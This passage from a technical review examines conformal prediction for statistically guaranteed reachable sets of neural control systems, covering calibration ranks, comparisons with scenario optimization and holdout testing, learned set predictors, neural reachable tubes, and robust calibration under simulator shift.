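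Hashemi and colleagues (2025) state their results for segmentation networks in this two-level form. With 8,000 calibration samples and the second-largest score, they guarantee 99.9% coverage with 0.997 confidence. For the Cityscapes street scenes, they used 921 samples, again with the second-largest score, and guarantee 99% coverage. They report 0.997 confidence there too, although the formula gives 0.999. By the same formula, using the second-largest of the quadcopter's 20,000 scores guarantees 99.99% coverage with only 59% confidence, and using the largest would raise the confidence to 86%.

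### Conformalized data-driven reachability

Conformalized data-driven reachability, the method with the linear surrogate, offers this kind of guarantee for whole flowpipes. In its first version, Huang and colleagues chose the radius with a procedure called Learn Then Test. It starts with a large radius and uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the true miscoverage is above ε. If the test rejects this hypothesis at level β, the procedure repeats the test with a slightly smaller radius. It keeps the last radius for which the hypothesis was rejected.

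The test computes the probability that so few scores would fall outside the radius if the true miscoverage were exactly ε. This is the binomial probability from the condition above, so for a single score, Learn Then Test gives the same k-th largest score as the direct formula, apart from differences due to the spacing of the candidate radii.

The first version calibrated a separate radius for each of five time steps and used a union bound, splitting ε and β equally across the steps. With ε = β = 0.05, this raises the minimum number of calibration trajectories from 59 to 459. Using a separate radius for each of the five state components at each step raises it to 3,105.

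With 4,800 calibration trajectories, the final set for the five-dimensional linear system was 14% larger by volume than the average-only rule's set under Gaussian noise and 41% larger under heavy-tailed Student-t noise. All 10,000 test trajectories stayed inside both kinds of set, so the larger sets needed for the extra confidence did not improve coverage in this experiment.

A second experiment measured the benefit by comparing the scores with their radii directly. Over 1,000 random splits, coverage was never below 95% with Learn Then Test, while the average-only rule fell below 95% in 6.5% of the splits. These percentages are poor estimates of the real risk because every split took its 1,000 calibration trajectories from the same pool of 1,200. Two calibration sets therefore shared about 830 trajectories, so their radii were bound to be similar.

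The latest version of the paper drops both Learn Then Test and the separate radii. Huang and colleagues now use one score for the whole trajectory and choose its rank from the binomial condition, so the minimum is 59 calibration trajectories for any horizon. They also repeated the experiment with 1,000 calibration sets of 100 trajectories each. Coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of the sets with their method, which uses the second-largest score, and in 44.2% with the average-only rule, which uses the fifth-largest. The Beta distribution predicts 3.7% and 43.6%. When they extended the horizon from five steps to 50, coverage with their method fell below 95% in 3.5% of the sets.

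In the comparison with direct calibration, 98.0% of scores were within the radius although the target was 95%. This choice of rank explains the difference, because the second-largest of 100 scores has an average coverage of 99/101, or 98.0%.

The extra volume shrinks as the calibration set grows. The last column converts it to the extra width in an average direction.

| Calibration trajectories | Extra volume | Extra width |
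|---|---|---|
| 59 | 39% | 7% |
| 100 | 27% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 0.6% |

Measurement noise uses up part of the miscoverage level. When the sensors were noisy, Huang and colleagues allowed 4% for the calibration and 1% for readings with unusually large noise. At 4%, they could no longer use the second-largest score from 100 trajectories and had to use the largest. Every test state was inside the resulting reachable sets for all three noise distributions they tried.

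A further test of the method used a nonlinear system, with a separate linear approximation for each time step. On average, 97.4% of scores were within the radius. Using a single linear model for all steps made the final set 2.8 times as large, and 67 times as large when the nonlinearity was five times as strong.

In the diffusion-model paper, Huang and colleagues also use Learn Then Test, with ε = 0.001 and β = 0.2. They divide β among the time steps but keep the full ε for each one. For a horizon of 300 steps, this would take at least 7,310 calibration trajectories. The limit on each step's miscoverage then holds for all 300 steps with only 80% confidence.

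### What more data does to the width

As the calibration set grows, the conformal radius converges to the true (1 − ε)-quantile of the score. Only a better surrogate or a different score can lower that quantile. The nine draws in the one-state example happened to give a radius close to it, but another nine might have given a much smaller or larger one.

The standard error of the radius is approximately

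√(ε(1 − ε)/L) / f,

where f is the density of the score at its true quantile. A low density means that few scores lie near the quantile, so neighbouring scores are far apart and the radius varies more.

Suppose the score is the size of one Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. At 95% coverage the true quantile is 1.96σ and the density there is 0.117/σ, so the radius has a standard error of 1.86σ/√L. This is 0.19σ for 100 trajectories, 0.06σ for 1,000 and 0.02σ for 10,000. The flowpipe's width varies by twice as much because inflation adds the radius on both sides. For 19 trajectories the formula is too crude, and an exact calculation gives a radius between 1.35σ and 3.21σ in 95% of calibration sets. Two engineers who follow the same procedure could therefore get margins that differ by a factor of two.

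At ε = 0.0001 the quantile is 3.89σ. With 20,000 trajectories, the formula gives a standard error of 0.17σ, but the actual value is closer to 0.2σ because the radius depends on only two extreme scores. The Gaussian tail is so steep that this error, about 5% of the radius, makes the true miscoverage vary by 71% of its target.

For the same reason, a confidence guarantee adds little width when the errors are Gaussian. The table gives the options for ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.001, with the median radius over many calibration sets.

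| Score used as radius | Calibration trajectories needed | Average true miscoverage | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 69,075 | 14% of ε | 4.42σ |
| 2nd largest | About 92,300 | 22% of ε | 4.29σ |
| 10th largest | About 226,600 | 44% of ε | 4.09σ |
| 100th largest | About 1,338,000 | 75% of ε | 3.96σ |
| Unlimited data | – | 100% of ε | 3.89σ |

The smallest calibration set gives a radius 14% above the true quantile. Using about three times as many trajectories reduces the excess to 5%, and adding more reduces it only slowly.

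With heavy-tailed errors, the smallest calibration set leads to much more excess inflation. If the error follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, as in the heavy-tailed experiment above, the largest of 69,075 scores is typically about 60% above the true quantile. Additional calibration data then helps more, because it lets the engineer avoid using the most extreme scores.

### Conformal prediction, scenario optimization and the holdout method

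*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with two older techniques that give guarantees of the same form.

*Scenario optimization* finds the smallest set of a given shape, such as an ellipsoid, that contains all the sampled states. The version in the comparison may discard some samples to make the set smaller. Its guarantee depends on the number of samples, the number discarded and the number of adjustable parameters in the shape. It can therefore construct and certify a set with the same data.

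The *holdout method* tests a finished set without changing it. The engineer draws M fresh trajectories, counts how many leave the set, and computes the highest miscoverage consistent with that count at confidence 1 − β. This upper bound on the true miscoverage may be higher or lower than the engineer hoped.

Scenario optimization adjusts only the radius when inflating a surrogate flowpipe, so its guarantee reduces to the binomial condition for the k-th largest score, where k − 1 is the number of discarded samples. Dietrich and colleagues prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimization give identical sets when both keep the same number of samples.

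The experiments used an ellipsoid around the reachable states of a Duffing oscillator, fitted to 1,500 samples, and a strict β of one in a billion. The first experiment compared conformal prediction with the holdout method, averaging the bounds over 50 trials.

| Test trajectories | Holdout bound on miscoverage | Conformal bound on miscoverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

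The conformal bound is looser in this comparison because the number of departures in the test determined the rank, which a conformal guarantee requires the engineer to fix in advance. To keep the guarantee valid, Dietrich and colleagues applied a union bound over every number of departures that could have occurred. They point out that an earlier paper used the observed number without this correction. An engineer who chooses k before looking at the scores does not need this correction.

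The second experiment compared conformal prediction with scenario optimization at ε = 0.05. With 72,347 samples, the two methods produced almost the same set, and both sets were smaller than the original ellipsoid. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced the volume by 3.2 from about 19.5, while scenario optimization discarded only six samples and reduced it by 0.2.

These two sets have different guarantees. Dietrich and colleagues chose the size of 1,047 so that the conformal set's true coverage would be within five percentage points of 95%. Its coverage could therefore be as low as 90%, whereas the scenario set covers at least 95% with the required confidence. Dietrich and colleagues also made the scenario set larger than necessary by using a simplified formula for the number of discarded samples, which gave six. The exact binomial condition permits 15.

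Dietrich and colleagues recommend conformal prediction for refining a poor reachable set when average coverage is enough. If the engineer also wants a confidence level, they prefer scenario optimization with a single parameter, which they say needs fewer samples. This is true only when conformal prediction uses the usual rank. The two methods need the same number of samples if the engineer picks the conformal rank from the binomial condition. In other cases, they suggest the holdout method, for tight bounds with few assumptions, or full scenario optimization, which finds the set and its guarantee together.

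The holdout method has another advantage for a surrogate flowpipe because it counts only the trajectories that leave the flowpipe itself. A trajectory that stays inside is not counted as a violation, even if its score exceeds the radius.

Testing a flowpipe on new flights takes as much data as calibrating it. All 10,000 of the quadcopter's test flights stayed inside the 2024 flowpipe. This shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of flights leave it, but the flowpipe was meant to guarantee 0.01%. Confirming 0.01% would take 29,956 test flights with none leaving, the same number that calibration with the largest score needs. If too many flights leave, the engineer has to enlarge the flowpipe and test it again on new flights.

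## Surrogates that predict sets instead of trajectories

A trajectory surrogate needs a propagation step for every new initial set, and this step took 160 seconds for the 2024 quadcopter network. A network can instead take a description of the initial set as input and output the reachable set directly.

When the network predicts a set, the score is the distance by which the true trajectory falls outside that set, as in direct calibration. This distance replaces the prediction error, which requires a predicted trajectory. The conformal rule stays the same, and the engineer enlarges the predicted set by the conformal radius.

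Distances are never negative, so this calibration can enlarge a predicted set but never shrink it. If the set is already far too large, the radius is zero and the set does not change.

### A Transformer that predicts zonotopes

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*, tried this on a system with five state components, one input and two measured outputs. The system is linear and has no neural controller, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on a neural control loop. The problem is hard because the equations are unknown, including how the outputs depend on the state. The method receives only noisy inputs and outputs, the number of state components and a bound on the noise.

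Zhang and colleagues predict output sets for a system in which each output is a fixed linear combination of the last five outputs and inputs, plus noise. They enclose all coefficients consistent with 50 data samples in a matrix zonotope and propagate the output sets through it. The predicted sets contain every possible output, but at the first predicted step they are already about seven times as wide as sets computed from the true equations.

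A network trained on these sets would learn to be just as loose, so Zhang and colleagues shrink them first. They move outwards from the centre along each generator, in both directions, until a test places the point outside the reachable set. They shorten the generator in proportion to the smaller of the two distances. Suppose a sound set is the interval [−3, 3], and the test rejects outputs below −0.4 and above 1. The smaller distance is 0.4, so the training label is [−0.4, 0.4], which leaves out outputs between 0.4 and 1.

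In theory, the test rejects only unreachable points. In the experiment, it rejected points outside the range of past trajectories, which may still be reachable. The labels are therefore not guaranteed to be correct, and coverage depends entirely on calibration.

The network is a Transformer, which processes a sequence of vectors. Each zonotope becomes nine vectors, one for its centre and eight for its generators. The network reads five consecutive zonotopes and predicts the next one. At run time, the first five are boxes fitted around the outputs of 500 trajectories. The network then predicts five further steps, using its own predictions as inputs.

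### The smallest inflation that contains an output

Let c be the centre of a predicted zonotope, G the matrix of its generators and y the observed output. The score is

s = min over β of max over i of |(y − c − Gβ)_i|, with every β_j between −1 and 1.

This is the distance from y to the nearest point of the zonotope, measured by the larger of the two component differences. A linear program computes it by minimising a number t subject to

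−t ≤ (y − c − Gβ)_i ≤ t and −1 ≤ β_j ≤ 1.

For example, suppose the centre is (1, 0) and the generators are (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.2). For the output (1.4, 0.5), the best choice is β = (1, 1), which gives the point (1.3, 0.3). The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the score is 0.2. Adding a square that extends 0.2 in each direction is just enough to include the output.

Zhang and colleagues used 200 calibration trajectories and a miscoverage level of 5%. The rank is ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191, so the radius is the tenth-largest score. They compute a separate radius for each step, which guarantees 95% coverage at each step but allows up to 25% of trajectories to leave the inflated sets at some point over five steps. They also describe a version for the whole horizon, which ranks each trajectory's largest score over all steps, but the published results use the separate radii.

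The table gives the average interval width at the first and third predicted steps, for three different ways of measuring the outputs.

| Sensors | Step | Range of simulated outputs | Sets from the true equations | Inflated Transformer sets | Sound data-driven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.254 | 0.451 | 0.680 | 3.298 |
| A | 3 | 0.219 | 0.442 | 0.729 | 6.256 |
| B | 1 | 0.132 | 0.281 | 0.423 | 2.048 |
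| B | 3 | 0.124 | 0.288 | 0.464 | 3.783 |
| C | 1 | 0.168 | 0.296 | 0.448 | 2.096 |
| C | 3 | 0.151 | 0.314 | 0.487 | 3.904 |

The Transformer's intervals are 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as those from the true equations, and the sound sets are five to nine times as wide as the Transformer's. Every test trajectory that Zhang and colleagues counted stayed inside at every step.

### Why 100% coverage is suspicious

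If the radius at some step is above zero, ten of the 200 calibration outputs lay outside the raw prediction by at least that radius, so about 5% of comparable test trajectories should leave the inflated set. None did in a test of up to 1,000 trajectories, and chance cannot explain that result.

The most likely explanation is that the raw predictions were already too wide and the radius was zero. This is consistent with the final sets being about three times as wide as the range of simulated outputs. Otherwise, the calibration and test conditions must have differed. The radii would show which explanation is right, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

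Calibration could shrink the sets if the score were the factor by which the zonotope must be scaled about its centre to just reach the output. In the example above, a zonotope a third of the original size would just reach the output (1.1, 0). *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops a related idea for regression and classification, using a linear program to choose scaling factors that keep the prediction sets small.

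The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. Anyone who can record 500 trajectories for five steps can probably record them for ten, fit a box around the later outputs and calibrate it. The simulated ranges suggest that this box would be much narrower than the Transformer's sets. The network is more useful if it can predict sets for new situations without new recordings, but this experiment did not test that.

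### Filtered test trajectories

Zhang and colleagues started with 1,000 test trajectories but counted only those whose first five outputs lay inside the fitted boxes. They correctly argue that applying the same filter to the calibration trajectories keeps the scores exchangeable, but the guarantee then covers only trajectories that pass the filter.

They do not report how many trajectories they removed, but it was probably few. Each box contains all 500 outputs used to fit it, so a new output exceeds the box's limit in a given direction with probability about 1/501. With two directions at each of five steps, the total probability is at most about 2%. If every removed trajectory counts as a departure, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

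The filter can serve as a safety check during operation. The first five outputs are known before the network makes a prediction, so the engineer can reject the prediction if any of them lies outside its box.

### Inflated sets as inputs

At run time, the published algorithm inflates each predicted set and feeds the inflated set back into the network. The inflation radius is not known until calibration is finished, and Zhang and colleagues describe calibration as running the network on its own predictions. The calibration scores therefore appear to come from feeding back uninflated sets, unlike at run time. If so, the guarantee holds only for the first predicted step.

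A neural network given a larger input set may predict a larger output set, which would make the later sets more conservative, but it need not. Suppose that in calibration the network receives an interval with a half-width of 0.5 and predicts another of the same size. With a radius of 0.1, the inflated half-width is 0.6. At run time the network receives this wider interval, which may be unlike its training data. If it then predicts a half-width of 0.35, the inflated half-width is only 0.45.

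The simplest remedy is to feed back the uninflated predictions and inflate only the copies used for safety checks, so that calibration and operation use the same procedure. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) states this requirement explicitly for a bound on state-estimation errors, assuming that the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed-loop process.

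In *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026) compute sound sets at widely spaced times and use a Transformer only for the steps in between. Each stretch between these times starts from a sound set, so prediction errors do not carry over into the next. The joint guarantee covers a single stretch, not the whole horizon.

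### Neural reachable tubes

An engineer can also work backwards and find the states from which a system will enter a forbidden region. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability identifies these states with a *value function*. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the region, negative inside it. For a controller π, let J_π(x) be the smallest value of l along the trajectory that starts at x. The trajectory enters the region exactly when J_π(x) ≤ 0. The value V(x) is the highest J_π(x) that any controller can achieve. The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which no controller can avoid the region.

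The standard method computes V on a grid. With 101 points per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs about a million points and a nine-dimensional one about 10¹⁸. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation that defines V. The controller computes its commands from the network's gradient, which makes the system a neural control loop.

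The learned value Ṽ can be too high, and a dangerous state then appears safe. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct this by raising the level that separates safe from unsafe states. The ideal level δ is the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails. They estimate it by simulation:

1. Start with δ so low that every state counts as safe.
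2. Draw N random states with Ṽ(x) > δ and simulate the loop from each.
3. If any runs fail, raise δ to the highest learned value among their starting states and return to step 2 with new samples.
4. Stop when no run fails.

The last round tests the final set on fresh data. Lin and Bansal require

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

to guarantee, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of the remaining states is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 75,683 samples per round. The exact binomial condition needs only 36,823. Repeating the test multiplies β by at most the number of rounds, which makes no practical difference here.

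The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set for a system of three cars that must avoid each other, which has nine state components. Of a million new starting states tested from the remaining set, about five led to a collision.

One bad prediction can remove many safe states. If the failing states have learned values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.37, the level rises to 0.37 everywhere. This happened with a deliberately undertrained single-car network whose errors were concentrated near one heading. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to sort the states into ten groups by expected error and corrected each group separately, which increased the safe volume by 35%.

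### Allowing some failures

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, also certify sets in which some simulated runs fail. If k of N runs fail, the guaranteed limit on the unsafe fraction is the smallest ε that meets the binomial condition for using the (k + 1)-th largest of N calibration scores. They derive this limit from both scenario optimization and conformal prediction. For a set fixed in advance, it is also the holdout bound in the comparison by Dietrich and colleagues. Trying many levels on the same samples requires a union bound, but with β = 10⁻¹⁶ for each level, a thousand levels raise the total β to only 10⁻¹³.

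The three-car example used 3,684,118 samples. A set without failures had a volume of 0.56, apparently as a fraction of the state space, and was at least 99.999% safe. Accepting 731 failures raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed safety to 99.974%.

They also retrained the value network on simulated outcomes, using a loss that weighted overcautious errors a thousandth as much as dangerous ones. The table lists the volumes certified as at least 99.99% safe.

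| System | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the no-go case, no level of the original network gave a usable safe set because the network ranked the states too poorly. Shifting the level could not correct this ranking, but retraining changed it.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the same correction to its learned value function. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the gap between the learned value and what the learned controller achieves.

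All these guarantees average over states sampled at random from a chosen distribution. A safety filter overrides another controller only when the system is close to danger, so it may operate mostly near the edge of the safe set, where failures are likely to be more common. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) avoids this problem by formally bounding the network's error, which gives sound inner and outer limits for the reachable set. *ConDR* (2026) instead trains the value function to be conservative, and reports a tighter tube and fewer collisions when the network acts as a safety filter.

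### Spheres around a robot arm

A robot arm that plans its next movement in half a second has little time for propagation. In *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict spheres that enclose the joints of a seven-joint arm during a short time interval. The network's inputs are the joints' starting positions and velocities, the planned movement and the time interval. The training labels come from SPARROWS, a sound method that encloses the arm's motion in spheres.

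Let c and r be the centre and radius of the true sphere, and ĉ and r̂ those of the predicted one. The score is

max(‖c − ĉ‖ + r − r̂, 0),

the smallest increase in radius that makes the predicted sphere contain the true one. If the centre is wrong by 1 cm, the true radius is 6 cm and the predicted radius is 6.2 cm, the score is 0.8 cm. Geometry then extends the joint spheres to the links between them.

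With 100,000 calibration samples and a miscoverage level of 0.1%, the margins ranged from 0.05 cm near the base to 0.75 cm at the far end. These figures conflict with the reported accuracy. The average errors were 0.87 cm for the centres and 0.12 cm for the radii, so the average score should be at least 0.75 cm. But the seven margins average only 0.42 cm, even though they should exceed 99.9% of the scores. At least one set of figures must be wrong or in different units.

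Kwon and colleagues multiply the coverages of eight spheres to get 0.999⁸, or 99.2%, for each time interval. This assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful for predictions from one network, but the union bound gives almost the same result.

The planner's choice of movement is a more serious problem. The planner searches for a movement whose predicted spheres avoid the obstacles, which may favour movements for which the spheres are misplaced or too small. The guarantee does not cover movements selected this way, because it applies only to movements drawn in the same way as the calibration samples.

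The learned spheres did not cause any collisions in the simulations, but they offered little advantage over SPARROWS.

| Obstacles | Successes in 100 trials, learned | Successes, SPARROWS | Planning time, learned | Planning time, SPARROWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 | 87 | 0.14 s | 0.16 s |
| 20 | 58 | 62 | 0.16 s | 0.18 s |
| 40 | 37 | 40 | 0.21 s | 0.24 s |

The time saving came from a second network that predicts how the spheres move when the plan changes. Without it, planning took as long as with SPARROWS or slightly longer.

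Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, vary the margin with the movement and the obstacle's position. Their network predicts the distance from an obstacle to the space the arm sweeps through, and the standard deviation of its error. On one arm, two predicted standard deviations covered 96.5% of the errors, while a fixed margin covered 91.2%, even though the predicted standard deviation was smaller on average. They call the fixed margin "conformal-style", but it is a Gaussian standard deviation. A conformal radius would have been calibrated to a chosen coverage level, so the comparison does not show that conformal margins cover too little.

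An engineer could combine the two ideas by dividing each score by its predicted standard deviation before calibration. Variable margins are more useful here than with a trajectory surrogate because each margin applies to one predicted set rather than to the whole initial set.

### When to predict sets

Set prediction is most useful when the initial set changes during operation. For example, the uncertainty in a drone's position estimate may change every second, and a planner may need a new reachable set each time. If propagating the initial set through a trajectory surrogate is too slow for the planner, a network that outputs the reachable set directly may be the only option.

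Some of these networks can keep a sound guarantee. The network in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) takes the initial set as input and outputs a candidate barrier certificate, a function whose level set the trajectories cannot cross. The result is sound because a separate check determines whether the certificate is valid, but this check must also be fast enough.

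A trajectory surrogate is usually better for a fixed initial set, because the engineer propagates the set only once. Its prediction-error score is also more robust than a distance-to-set score to changes in where trajectories start.

If the initial set varies in operation, it must vary in the same way in the calibration data. Each calibration example should pair an initial set with one trajectory that starts in it. The guarantee then averages over initial sets, so coverage may be poor for an unusual one.

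## Checking the result and recognising failure

Checking an inflated flowpipe requires trajectories that were not used in training or calibration. Hashemi and colleagues measure the share of these trajectories whose score is at most the conformal radius and the share that lies in the inflated flowpipe.

### Reading the two measurements

The share of scores within the radius tests the conformal rule directly, so it should be close to 1 − ε. With L calibration and M test trajectories, chance moves it by a standard deviation of about

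√(ε(1 − ε)(1/L + 1/M)).

For ε = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories of each kind, this is one percentage point. A result of 93.5% is therefore not worrying, but 90% is. A result far above the target means the radius is larger than necessary, perhaps because the engineer used a stricter rank or real conditions are milder than the simulated ones.

The containment theorem guarantees that, on the same set of trajectories, the share inside the flowpipe is at least the share with scores within the radius. If the first share is lower, some trajectories started outside the initial set or the propagation code has an error. If it is much higher, the propagated set is loose or the Minkowski sum covers too much.

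One quadcopter test used stronger noise than the calibration and had a guaranteed coverage of 80%. The radius covered 88.58% of the scores, and the flowpipe contained all 10,000 test trajectories. Of the 20 percentage points above the guarantee, 8.58 came from the calibration and 11.42 from the propagated set and the Minkowski sum.

A flowpipe can also pass the test after its calibration has failed. In the quadcopter test, every trajectory stayed inside the flowpipe even though the radius covered only 49.64% of the scores. The same radius might not be enough with a tighter propagation method or a smaller initial set.

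### Why a plot is not enough

Papers usually plot a flowpipe as one state component against time, or as two components against each other. A trajectory that leaves the band in any of these plots is outside the flowpipe. Hashemi and colleagues point out that a trajectory can also be outside the flowpipe while staying within the band in every plot.

For example, a three-dimensional set might contain every point whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1 and have absolute values that add up to at most 2. Its projection along each axis is a full square. The point (1, 1, 1) falls inside all three squares, but it is outside the set because its coordinates add up to 3. A trajectory with 1,200 components has many more ways to fall outside a set while falling inside its two-dimensional projections.

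The reliable way to test whether a trajectory lies in a star set is to solve a linear program for coefficients that satisfy the set's inequalities and reproduce the whole trajectory. If the flowpipe is a union of stars, the trajectory only has to lie in one of them. This test takes far more computation than comparing a score with a radius, which may be why Hashemi and colleagues checked 300,000 scores but tested only 10,000 trajectories for inclusion.

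### When the real system differs from the simulator

Tests on fresh simulated flights cannot detect errors in the simulator, and these errors can greatly reduce coverage. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images, with conformal regions computed from 1,000 synthetic images. Coverage was close to the target on other synthetic images, but on two sets of real images the regions for orientation covered only 9–13% and 21–27% of cases. To restore 90% coverage on the worse set, the region would have to contain about 78% of all possible orientations.

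*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this failure as silent, because the regions keep a plausible size and shape. An inflated flowpipe has the same weakness, because its width depends on the simulated errors and stays the same however large the real errors become.

### Robust conformal inference

Robust conformal inference uses a larger radius to allow for a limited difference between the two distributions. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed the method in *Robust Validation* (2020). Hashemi and colleagues applied it to flowpipes, measuring the difference by the *total variation distance* τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

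Let p be the rank of the calibration score used as the radius. A new simulated score is within the radius with probability at least p/(L + 1). For a real score, the probability can be lower by at most τ, so

Pr[R ≤ R(p)] ≥ p/(L + 1) − τ.

To make the right-hand side at least 1 − ε, the engineer chooses

p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε + τ)⌉.

The radius is therefore roughly the (1 − ε + τ)-quantile of the simulated scores. The rank must not exceed L, which gives the smallest possible calibration set:

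L ≥ (1 − ε + τ)/(ε − τ) = 1/(ε − τ) − 1.

The table shows the effect for ε = 0.05. The last column gives the radius for a single Gaussian error with standard deviation σ and unlimited calibration data.

| τ | Quantile | Minimum calibration trajectories | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 1.96σ |
| 0.02 | 97% | 33 | 2.17σ |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 | 2.58σ |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 999 | 3.29σ |
| 0.05 or more | – | No number is enough | No finite radius |

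No guarantee is possible once τ reaches ε. Suppose 5% of real flights suffer a fault that the simulator never produces. The errors on those flights can be arbitrarily large, so no radius calculated from simulated flights can guarantee 95% coverage. For the quadcopter's 99.99% flowpipe, τ would have to be below 0.0001.

The direct argument above is enough for total variation, which the theorem of Cauchois and colleagues does not cover. Their theorem uses distances that become infinite if the real system produces scores that the simulator never does. With such a distance, a finite radius exists for every ε, given enough data, but the engineer has to rule out unsimulated faults.

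The distance between the score distributions is never greater than the distance between the trajectory distributions, because every event about scores is also an event about trajectories. The distance between scores can be much smaller. A quadcopter trajectory contains the effects of 1,200 noise values, which is enough to recognise an 80% increase in noise variance almost every time. The distance between trajectories is therefore close to 1, while the distance between scores in that experiment was about 0.14.

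### The shift experiments

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method by changing the noise in their simulator and treating the changed version as the real system. The ordinary radius comes from the usual rule at the guaranteed level, and the robust radius includes the allowance for τ.

| | Quadcopter | Quadcopter | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance after the change | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
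| Guaranteed coverage | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Allowance τ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Estimated distance | 0.1445 | 0.2395 | 0.2085 |
| Quantile for the robust radius | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Scores within the ordinary radius | 70.86% | 49.64% | 55.73% |
| Scores within the robust radius | 88.58% | 80.50% | 95.87% |
| Trajectories in the ordinary flowpipe | 100% | 100% | 56.52% |
| Trajectories in the robust flowpipe | 100% | 100% | 95.91% |

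The van der Pol result is the clearest evidence for the correction. The ordinary flowpipe fell more than 20 percentage points short of its 77% target, while the robust one exceeded it by almost 19. For the quadcopter, the flowpipe had enough slack to meet its target without the correction, although the ordinary radius failed in both cases.

The van der Pol figures also show why the robust radius is conservative. At the ordinary radius, coverage fell by about 21 points, the maximum the estimated distance allows. At the robust radius, it fell by fewer than four points, from 99.5% to 95.87%. The rule has to account for that maximum loss at every radius, but stronger Gaussian noise causes a much smaller loss far out in the tail, where both systems have few scores.

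If the variance of a single Gaussian error rises by 20%, the total variation distance is 0.044, and coverage at the ordinary 95% radius falls to 92.6%. A radius of 2.15σ, where σ is the old standard deviation, would restore 95% coverage. The robust rule uses the 99.4% quantile, which gives a wider radius of 2.75σ.

The 2025 powertrain experiment, which also allowed for 20% more noise variance, used τ = 0.04. Its rank formula applies the finite-sample correction twice. This raises the rank only from 9,901 to 9,902, but it increases the minimum calibration set size from 99 to 199.

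The value of τ is a more serious concern. Hashemi and colleagues state that 0.04 is a valid upper bound but do not explain how they obtained it. This value is slightly too low even for a single Gaussian error that consists entirely of noise. If the score is the largest of 100 independent errors of this kind, the distance is about 0.25, because the largest error varies less between flights, which makes a 10% increase easier to recognise. The distance could be below 0.04 if most of the powertrain's score comes from surrogate bias, but the paper reports no measured coverage for this experiment, only plots of eight of the 27 state components.

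### Where the value of τ comes from

The main objection to the method is that engineers rarely know τ. In the 2024 experiments, Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 trajectories of each system. An engineer with that many real trajectories could calibrate on them directly and would not need τ. The experiments therefore confirm the theorem but do not show that the method is practical.

Smaller samples are not precise enough. The derivation requires only a bound on how far the share of real scores below any threshold can fall short of the simulated share. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, discussed in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, gives such a bound. With M real flights and 95% confidence, its margin of error is √(ln 20/(2M)). For 300 flights the margin is 0.07, so even if the measured difference is zero, the engineer cannot rule out a shift larger than ε = 0.05,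 although 300 flights are more than enough to calibrate a 95% flowpipe. A margin of 0.01 would take about 15,000 flights.

The limit might instead come from engineering knowledge, such as a supplier's specification that the noise variance is at most 20% above its nominal value. But then the engineer can simulate several noise levels up to that limit, calibrate at each one, and keep the largest radius. In the Gaussian example, this gives 2.15σ instead of 2.75σ. The robust rule is useful mainly when the engineer can limit the size of the shift but cannot simulate the shift itself.

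Cauchois and colleagues propose a method for estimating plausible shifts from existing data, which they call well motivated but heuristic. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) combines the two approaches for motion planning, using a diffusion model to represent the environment and robust conformal prediction to allow for the remaining differences between the model and the real data.

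Lindemann and colleagues also describe a version based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. It allows every score to move by a small amount and a small fraction of scores to change arbitrarily. This suits a simulator that is slightly wrong in every flight, an error that total variation may treat as a large shift.

If real flights continue after deployment and an occasional departure is acceptable, the engineer can adjust the radius over time. In the adaptive method that Lindemann and colleagues describe, the working miscoverage level rises after each score within the radius and falls after each score beyond it. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, it rises by 0.0005 or falls by 0.0095, so 19 successes balance one failure. The method needs no limit on the shift, but it guarantees only average coverage over the long run, not coverage on any particular flight.

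### A different initial distribution

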